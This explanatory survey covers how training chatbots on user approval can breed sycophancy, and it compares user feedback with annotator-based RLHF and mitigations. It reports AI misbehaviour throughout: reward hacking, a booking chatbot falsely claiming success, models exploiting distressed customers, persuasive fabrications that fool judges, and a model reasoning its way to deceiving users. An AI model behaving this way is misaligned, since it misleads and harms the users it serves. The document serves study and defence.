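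### Training for an audience's approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained language models directly on audience approval. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, and 20 simulated people with different biographies each picked the one they preferred. The model then trained on the majority's choice. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. The training was fairly lightweight by the standards used earlier, because it changed only small sets of added weights in two models with about 8 billion parameters each.

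Another model checked 1,024 new messages for problems. The table shows the share with each problem before training and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
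| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

El and Zou emphasise relative changes, such as a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Qwen's 39.6% increase in sales misrepresentation amounts to about four more pitches. Llama's posts became more accurate even though the audience liked them better.

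The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, income and similar data. Populist rhetoric and sales misrepresentation rose again, but campaign disinformation was unchanged on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. They also showed real people pairs of Llama's product descriptions, and people chose the trained version 56.2% of the time. This confirms that descriptions from a model trained on a simulated audience can appeal to a real one, but the test did not measure whether real buyers would notice and reject false claims.

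The experiments support a weaker conclusion than the headline figures suggest. Rewarding approval often increased bad behaviour even though the models had instructions to stay truthful, but most of the increases were small, and one of the largest changes was a decrease.

### What takes intent and what doesn't

The booking chatbot learned to deceive users because it sometimes wrote "your flight is booked" after an error, users approved, and the update made such replies more likely. This required neither a plan by the model nor intent by the developer. The same is true of the targeting of vulnerable users and of the invented product details that El and Zou reported.

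In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, people had a goal and put it in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues studied what happens when a business does this secretly. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited her lack of money as a reason.

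Of the 15 models tested, 14 promoted the business's goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or financial trouble to do so. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. Across the nine open-source models, the rate of replies that exploited what the customer had said rose by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who said money was no issue. No user feedback was involved, so these results show that many models can already exploit a weakness when told to, but not whether rewards would teach them to.

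It is harder to determine whether a trained model itself has anything like intent. Williams and colleagues asked a therapy model to write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even when this meant misreading her description, and it often supported deceiving her for her supposed benefit. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but they draw no firm conclusion about intent because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its replies.

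An auditor with access to the prompt can read a business's hidden goal there, but a habit learned from rewards shows up only in how the chatbot behaves, and perhaps only with certain users.

### Chatbots that adapt to one person

A chatbot that learns from a single user doesn't need a cue to tell her apart from others. If she rewards encouragement to drink, all of its feedback favors that encouragement, instead of 2% of it. Williams and colleagues expect that a separate version for each user would make the effects worse, but they did not test any such versions.

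A small personal scheme is also less likely to find harmful replies. Suppose a safety-trained model drafts a certain harmful reply once in a thousand attempts, and the software picks the best of four drafts. After 50 messages, there is only about an 18% chance that the reply has appeared among the drafts. A scheme that changes the weights can reach such a reply gradually, since each slightly more indulgent reply makes the next one more likely.

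The booking result carries over most directly, because users can't see a failed tool call, however many of them there are. El and Zou's results are less relevant because their reward was the majority's choice, so a message had to appeal to many people at once.

The political experiments suggest that information about a person makes a chatbot only slightly more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave their 2025 models information about participants, such as their initial opinions and their reasons for them, persuasion rose by only 0.43 points on average. But those models had not spent weeks learning which arguments work on each person. Users may not be protected much by the fact that the effect fades, either, because a chatbot they use every day can repeat its case. The 2026 experiments did not test daily use, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the practical consequences may depend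 on how often people talk to such systems.

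## How does this compare with reinforcement learning from human feedback at scale?

Standard RLHF differs from most of the schemes described so far in the source of the signal and the size of the update. If an RLHF-trained chatbot flatters people less than one that learns from its users' thanks, either difference could be the reason, so it helps to consider them separately.

| | Little or no change to the weights | Full-scale training |
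|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators judge | Picking among drafts with a reward model fitted to annotators' choices | InstructGPT and many commercial chatbots since |
| Users judge | Reranking at BlenderBot and Chai, Alexa's rewrites | Meta's training on hearts, Cursor's coding models |

Comparing systems within a column shows the effect of the signal, and comparing within a row shows the effect of scale. Few experiments isolate either effect, and many commercial systems combine both kinds of signal.

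### Hearts in full-scale training

Han and colleagues object to standard RLHF because annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of ordinary users. They added users' heart reactions to the full-scale training of Meta's chatbot and kept two rewards from annotators. The experiment is useful because they trained three versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same procedure, changing only the weight given to the heart reactions.

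Han and colleagues trained the reward model for hearts on a million logged replies. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled the replies that had received one until these made up 10% of the examples. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' comparisons of replies, scored helpfulness and safety. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three resulting versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

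| Weight on hearts | Replies that drew a heart | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report these changes in hearts as increases of 9.7% and 28%. With the larger increase, 1,280 replies in a million drew a heart instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. The interval's calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

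The reported drops in helpfulness, 4% and 16%, are hard to interpret because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. If every reply lost 0.07 points, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the new one about 52% of the time. A loss of 0.25 points corresponds to about 56%.

The farewells were the most visible reward hack, but they probably explain little of the gain. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. At the highest weight, the chatbot wrote about 20,800 more of them per million replies. If each had the same advantage as in the training data, they would have accounted for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest may have come from tone, since the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed.

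Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas BlenderBot's reranking led it to ask more. Hearts and replies both seem to measure approval, but they had opposite effects because people often leave a heart when they are finished, while the reranking rewarded messages that users answered.

Annotators' judgements had to offset weaknesses in the hearts model. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering out the examples that caused these low scores, but this made little difference, so they relied on the safety reward instead. The rate of safety violations still rose slightly.

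None of this shows whether users were better off. The helpfulness score might have fallen because the replies were less helpful, or because annotators undervalue warmth that users want. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a user's approval is weak evidence that a reply was good for them.

### Coding models that learn every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses a much denser signal. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, and the programmer can accept each suggestion or reject it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the probability of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for making a suggestion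 is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accept roughly as many suggestions as before and reject fewer. A reward that counted only acceptances would not have trained the model to withhold suggestions.

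Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, the coding model that once learned to make broken tool calls. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The developers collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, convert them into rewards and adjust all the model's weights. They then test the new version and release it if it isn't significantly worse. In a live comparison, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, though the account gives no margins of error.

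Full-scale training on users' reactions can therefore be fast, partly because the reactions should come from the version that the developers are about to update. Training on reactions to an older model's behaviour is more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

A surviving edit is also better evidence than immediate approval, because the programmer has had time to run the code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that this kind of training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with, since people trying to finish a task will complain. Their example only partly supports this. When Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, the developers noticed by monitoring how often it edited code, and they had to change the reward to stop it.

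### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Willison (2025) quotes a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius" and recommended investing $30,000 in it.

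The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment is that each may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and likely amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI does not claim that the ratings alone caused the problem, and it has not published a comparison with a version trained without them.

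Adding a reward can weaken the others even if their weights don't change. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness and safety fell from 100% to 77% of the total weight when hearts were added with a weight of 0.3. OpenAI has not disclosed its weights, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for GPT-4o.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in small-scale live tests (A/B tests) seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of the evaluations that could have held up the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

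The live tests measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. A test can reveal a fault in the reward only if it measures something other than the reward, and the company had just started to train on thumbs ratings. Higher ratings in the test could therefore show that the training had worked without showing that the model was better for anyone. The same is true of the increase in hearts at Meta.

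After the release, OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback, and by Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. User feedback may therefore have helped reveal the problem as well as cause it.

In its first statement about the episode, which Willison quotes, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and that no single default could suit all of them. At that scale, a faulty update can reach a very large number of people in a few days. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when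 A/B tests look good.

### Annotators also reward agreement

An early study suggested that annotators' judgements don't reliably discourage sycophancy, so companies may not avoid it just by leaving out users' ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the study also examined the judgements behind such training.

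Sharma and colleagues used 15,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these labels. All else being equal, a reply that matched the user's beliefs and preferences was more likely to be picked, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. Crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies. But the effects were small, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points.

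Sharma and colleagues next took 266 misconceptions and used the reward model from Claude 2's training to score replies that endorsed each one and replies that corrected it. That model had been trained on helpfulness judgements from human annotators and harmlessness judgements from an AI. The endorsement scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the most difficult misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

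The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 drafts. The results therefore show what might happen if a model became very good at defending false beliefs, not how often ordinary flattery is preferred. Crowdworkers also judged pairs of replies. They tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold these misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes can't have come from wanting to be right. Using annotators who aren't the user removes that source of error, but they can still lack the knowledge to judge the replies, and these crowdworkers had no internet access to look things up.

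### Did annotators train a model to mislead them?

Wen and colleagues reported a more serious effect of the standard procedure. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge the results. The judges had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after |
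|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more accurate. In the question task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the few tests the judges had time to write. The judges put in at least as much effort as before, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

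There is now reason to doubt these results. In the blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Carroll is unlikely to be predisposed to doubt that claim, since he also co-wrote the study in which chatbots learned to deceive simulated users.

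The experiments may still show that convincing errors can fool people who have only a few minutes to check, but they are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such errors. Williams and colleagues cited Wen and colleagues to connect their simulated users to real people, and that argument is now weaker too.

Not all three rewards represent annotators. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users enter a prompt and vote for one of two models' replies. The programming reward was an automatic check that the researchers designed to imitate the judges.

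### Do users reward agreement more than annotators do?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to three sets of human choices, which makes it possible to compare the two groups. The Chatbot Arena votes came from users. The HH-RLHF choices, which Sharma and colleagues also used, came from crowdworkers who were told to judge as if they had written the requests themselves. The Community Alignment choices came from annotators in five countries, and its creators designed the set to capture differences in values.

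A language model rated each reply's agreement with the user on a seven-step scale and judged whether the user's claim was valid. Its judgements of whether an agreement was inappropriate matched human experts' about 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable.

| Who judged | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships | Low-stakes claims | High-stakes claims |
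|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +3.4 | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| Users (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 | +23.4 | +7.8 | +16.3 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

Overall, when the two replies differed in agreeableness, users and crowdworkers both picked the more agreeable one 59% of the time. The annotators in Community Alignment did so 52% of the time, so groups of annotators can differ from each other at least as much as annotators differ from users.

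The groups diverged in the cases that matter most for advice, where users made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply in these cases by 23.4 points, and crowdworkers by 3.4. As the stakes rose, the voters' preference for agreement grew and the crowdworkers' shrank. This fits Shapira and colleagues' suspicion that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies.

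However, the three datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the replies. Some of the narrower categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, and with so few, sampling error alone could move a figure by more than ten points. Chatbot Arena voters also have less at stake than someone who has just described a real quarrel, because many of them come to compare models. A fair test would have both groups judge the same replies in the same conversations, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not do.

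They found that much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right about a fact. They conclude that human feedback doesn't simply teach models to flatter people. But it can still teach a broader habit of agreeing, as happened with the model that practised confirming correct divisors.

Developers often replace some of the annotators with a language model that judges replies by written criteria, as Anthropic did for harmlessness in Claude 2. These criteria can still reward agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, the criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

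For each of 20 such values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with criteria that promoted either the value or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models inappropriately agreed with users 39.9% of the time when the criteria promoted the value and 36.9% when they promoted its opposite, compared with 37.9% under neutral criteria. The researchers had deliberately picked values that were likely to produce this effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference went in either direction.

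### Does more training make a chatbot more sycophantic?

There is less evidence on scale. Sharma and colleagues optimised against the Claude 2 reward model in two ways, by selecting the best of up to 32 drafts and by full reinforcement learning. Selecting among drafts reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to fit the user's belief, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat the mistake and to give biased feedback on users' arguments.

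The same reward model thus reduced one form of sycophancy in the lightweight scheme and increased it in full-scale training. Scale may not be the cause of the difference, because the two experiments also started from different models and used different prompts. But the results show that whether that form of sycophancy rises or falls depends on more than who supplied the judgements.

Some of the sycophancy may arise before preference training. Sharma and colleagues found that it was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. Yao and colleagues' models also gave way to objections after learning to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Using annotators' preferences instead of users' can't prevent a habit the model already has, although a reward that strongly discouraged the habit might remove it.

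Changing the prompt without changing the weights can also have a large effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Training the smaller Llama model for 1,000 steps on the criteria that promoted agreement raised its rate by about two points more than training on neutral criteria did. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it shows that adding a profile to the prompt can affect agreement at least as much as training does.

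When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested irrelevant context, a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points, while someone else's profile made little difference. Jain and colleagues had found that irrelevant context made several models more agreeable. They used ordinary conversations from a public dataset, which may have encouraged a more personal tone than technical questions do. If so, the style of the earlier conversation could matter even when it contains nothing about the user.

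### What annotators add and what they lack

The table compares the usual form of RLHF with training on users' signals at both scales. Several of the differences depend on how a company runs its product rather than on the kind of signal.

| | Annotators, full-scale training | Users, full-scale training | Users, small updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | Two or more replies to the same prompt, along with instructions | Usually one reply, in her own conversation | Usually one reply, in her own conversation |
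| Density of the signal | One judgement for every comparison the company pays for | From a heart on 0.1% of replies at Meta to a response to every suggestion in Cursor Tab | Ratings are rare, but software can score every follow-up message |
| Cost | Pay for each judgement, plus training | Almost nothing per judgement, but 256 high-end processors for one to two days at Meta | Little or no training, though reranking requires extra drafts |
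| Speed | Often months between releases | About five hours per version of Composer | Immediate for a saved correction, daily for Alexa's rewrites |
| Coverage | Any prompt the developer chooses, including rare and dangerous ones | Real requests, but mostly from people who react | The same, with far less data if the system learns from one person |
| Knowledge of the individual | Only what the prompt contains | The user knows her situation, but training averages over many users | The system can keep separate notes or weights for each user |
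| Checks before release | Time for extensive testing of a fixed model | Automatic tests for each version at Cursor, several stages of testing at OpenAI | Developers can test the scheme in advance, but rarely every update |

The main advantage of annotators over users is that a company can instruct them. It can tell them to check facts, to look for the other person's side of a quarrel or to reward a justified refusal. It can also have a second annotator review the first one's decisions. Users follow their own standards, and the company can't ask them to judge a reply again more carefully. But the instructions reflect the company's idea of a good reply, and if that idea is wrong, annotators can still apply it consistently.

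Comparing two replies to the same prompt also makes credit assignment easier. Because the prompt is the same for both, the reason one wins must lie in the replies. A heart might instead reflect the topic, an earlier turn or the user's mood. Han and colleagues estimated how much this comparison matters by splitting up annotated pairs, so that the reward model was trained on only one reply to each prompt. Its accuracy at predicting annotators' preferences fell by only about 3%, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew. But the test used deliberate judgements about isolated replies, so it shows only that unpaired data can work when the labels are good.

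Annotators also have the advantage of not being involved in the user's quarrel, but the instructions used for HH-RLHF reduced that advantage by putting crowdworkers in the user's place. This makes sense when the user wants a recipe, because her taste matters. But when she has quarreled with her sister, annotators must adopt her point of view without knowing what she knows about her sister.

Annotators never find out what happened after a reply, and users usually rate it before they know. Cursor's software can check later whether an edit is still in the code, but software can't detect whether two sisters are speaking again, so the developer would have to ask the user.

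## What keeps the reward tied to the user's interests?

The developer can ask the user again on Monday and use that answer as the reward instead of her first "yes". Developers can also reward something other than approval, or limit when approval counts and how much it can change the system.

### Asking once the outcome is known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared early and late judgements of a chatbot for shoppers. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have three models to choose from. The chatbot can see the price and eight features of each, but the customer has to ask about them. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, made its buying decisions and chose the store with the better service. It made this choice straight after the conversations for one set of training data, and after learning whether what it had bought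 met its requirement for the other.

Liang and colleagues scored an unsuitable purchase as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. When they trained Llama-2-7B on the immediate judgements, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase score was −0.71, so at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. When they trained it on the later judgements, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the average purchase score was +0.18.

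They then had 200 people shop with two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on later judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew whether the item was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen no difference. The evidence is narrower than it might seem with 200 participants, because they read prepared answers in only ten shopping scenarios, but the second version did consistently better across those scenarios.

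The two kinds of judgement differ in whose probabilities they use. In simplified form,

$$\text{immediate} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s), \qquad \text{later} = \sum_s p(s)\,U(s).$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K resolution, and $U(s)$ is what the purchase is worth in that state. The chatbot can influence $b(s)$, the customer's belief after the conversation, but not $p(s)$, the actual or simulated probability. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution, but the chatbot says one does and the customer becomes 95% sure. The immediate value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the later value is −1. If the chatbot tells the truth and the customer buys nothing, both values are 0. The false claim therefore scores higher than the truth under immediate feedback but lower under later feedback.

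Later feedback still fails when the user can't see what she missed. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two qualified, at $950 and $770, but the model trained on later judgements mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, and because the racks did adjust, nothing she learned afterwards would have lowered her rating. The training also had little effect on a standard test of sycophancy, where the rate fell from 68.5% to 66.7%.

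Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them with a language model. Even when the small chatbot's own model ran the simulation, purchases averaged +0.12. They argue that errors in the simulation create no incentive for the chatbot to mislead, because the simulator isn't given the chatbot's claims. But training could still favour advice that works only in the simulation. If simulated sisters always forgive after a weekend, for example, the chatbot will learn to recommend waiting. No reference lists how a real sister will react, the way a product table lists whether a television has 8K resolution.

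Retention is also a late signal, but it doesn't include the user's judgement of the outcome. She may come back because the advice worked or because the quarrel with her sister got worse, and she may not come back because they have made up. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for chatbots that serve long-term well-being, points out that retention targets reward continued use even when less use would be better.

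### Rewarding results that software can check

For some tasks, the reward doesn't have to depend on anyone's opinion. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training language models, describes training in which a program supplies the reward, for example by running a unit test or comparing an answer with the correct one. For the chatbot that claimed success after a failed booking, the program could check the airline's records, and "Your flight is booked" would get no reward without a booking, however pleased the user was.

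The check has to cover what the user wanted. If every completed booking earned a reward, the chatbot could learn to talk hesitant people into trips. The table lists some possible checks and what each would miss.

| Conversation | What software could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | The tests pass | Security flaws, or code that nobody else can read |
| Booking a trip | The airline's record matches the request | Whether the chatbot pushed the user into the request |
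| Fixing a faulty device | The fault doesn't recur within a week | Users who gave up and stopped using the device |
| Mathematics homework | The answer is correct | Whether the student learned anything |
| A quarrel, a bereavement or a choice between two jobs | Only side facts, such as a train time | The advice itself |

Computed rewards can also fail to track the goal. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. For conversations in the last row, rewarding only the facts would leave the advice roughly the same as the starting model's, including any sycophancy.

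### Letting approval count only above a floor

If a developer wants to keep approval in the reward, the usual method is a weighted sum, as in Meta's experiment with hearts:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = A + H + wP.$$

Here $A$ is a reply's accuracy, $H$ its helpfulness, $P$ the user's approval and $w$ the weight on approval. The alternative is a gate, which counts approval only if accuracy and helpfulness reach minimum levels $a$ and $h$:

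$$R_{\text{gate}} = A + H + wP \cdot \mathbf{1}[A \ge a \text{ and } H \ge h].$$

The last factor is 1 if the reply meets both minimums and 0 otherwise. Suppose again that a user thinks muscle turns into fat without exercise, and that three possible replies have the invented scores below. The weight is 1, and the minimums are 7 for accuracy and 5 for helpfulness.

| Reply | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Approval | Total without approval | Weighted sum | With the gate |
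|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the mistake | 3 | 6 | 10 | 9 | **19** | 9 |
| Corrects it curtly | 9 | 6 | 2 | **15** | 17 | 17 |
| Corrects it kindly | 8 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 18 | **18** |

The weighted sum gives the highest reward to the endorsement. If approval is left out of the reward, the curt correction scores highest. With the gate, the kind correction scores highest, because approval then decides only between acceptable replies.

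A weight between 0.5 and 0.83 would also favour the kind correction, so careful tuning could work here. But training produces replies with extreme scores. If a more flattering endorsement scored 20 for approval, the gate would still select the kind correction, but no weight would. A weight below one-third would select the curt correction, and a weight above that would select the flattery.

Researchers have tested gates mostly on problems with known answers. *StructReward* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images and text, multiplies the credit for good intermediate steps by the correctness of the final answer. The total reward is at most 0.10 for a wrong answer, all of it for format, and up to 1.21 for a right one.

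*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) found that without such a condition, models trained on mathematics or programming lost correctness in nearly every setting when they received a second reward, such as one for brevity. The small model Qwen3-4B solved 22.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts when the brevity reward was simply added, compared with 58.1% when brevity counted only after correctness. In the latter case, its answers were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. The paper also proves, for a simplified version of the training, that adding rewards together favours whichever is more reliably obtained. For a chatbot that may well be agreement, although none of these results involved users' approval.

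A gate is only as reliable as the score it checks. If the accuracy model also overrates flattering answers, the user's endorsement of them will pass the gate. In a quarrel, there may be no accuracy score to check.

### Floors for the average reply

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a limit on harm while training for helpfulness. Annotators judged the two separately, and a second model learned to give each reply a cost $C$, which is positive for harmful replies and negative for safe ones. Training then looked for

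$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big],$$

where $J_R$ is the average helpfulness reward and $J_C$ the average cost plus a safety margin. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below, so the developer doesn't have to guess a weight.

After three rounds, the share of harmful replies had dropped from 53.1% to 2.5% on the test prompts, many of which invited harm. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

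The original aim was to make every reply safe, but this was too hard to enforce, so the constraint limits only the average cost. The average can stay within the limit even when a minority of replies are harmful. If 98 replies in a hundred have a cost of −1 and two have a cost of +10, the average is −0.78, well within a limit of zero. A chatbot that encourages drinking only among the 2% of its users who are vulnerable could therefore satisfy the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs. *Multi-Reward Hacking* also found that constrained training could lose correctness, so a constraint does not guarantee that a minimum standard is met.

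Developers can also aim for a target level of reward instead of the maximum. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes constrained PPO, which does this. The target is the point beyond which true quality starts to fall, which was a reward of 2 in the earlier example with quality and agreeableness. But finding that point requires some measurement of true quality, which the developer lacked to begin with.

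### Limiting what one user can teach

Four further limits follow from how these systems learn. The case for them here rests on reasoning about design, not on trials that compared systems with and without each limit.

The first safeguard is to remember a user's preferences about style, where she has the final say, but not her opinions about facts such as the capital of Australia. The chatbot should still remember facts about her own life, such as an allergy, because it needs them and she usually knows them best. The boundary is hard to draw, since "be supportive" and "don't lecture me about risks" sound like style but change what the chatbot tells her. Training for warmth raised error rates, so a developer would also have to test whether a style preference makes answers less accurate.

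A cap on learning limits how far one user's feedback can move the chatbot from the shared version. In the muscle example, weak optimisation raised endorsement of the mistake from 30% to 41%. Ten rounds of that size would raise it to 98%, whereas a cap equal to one round's change would keep it at 41%. A periodic reset also stops the build-up, but the user loses the adjustments she wanted, and the drift can start again. The cap should apply to agreement specifically, because a general limit on KL divergence could allow a complete switch to agreeing, which may add only 0.69 nats, while blocking a harmless change in length.

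Developers can also keep a comparison group by randomly assigning some users to a version that doesn't learn from approval. They need to compare the groups on something other than approval, such as regret a week later, and to look at different types of user separately. Suppose 20% of users normally regret the advice they get, and learning from approval raises this to 40% among the 2% who are vulnerable. The overall rate rises only to 20.4%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 158,000 users in each group. Detecting the rise among vulnerable users alone would take about 80 of them in each group, which means roughly 4,000 users per group, since only 2% are vulnerable.

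Identifying vulnerable users has its own risk, because a system could learn to exploit the label. Developers could keep the label out of the training data, or test with invented users who differ only in how they describe themselves. Anderson and colleagues propose comparing which users receive affirmation, disagreement or refusal, and repeating the same scenarios after major updates. But tests with invented users can cover only the differences between users that the developer thought to include.

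### Correcting sycophancy directly

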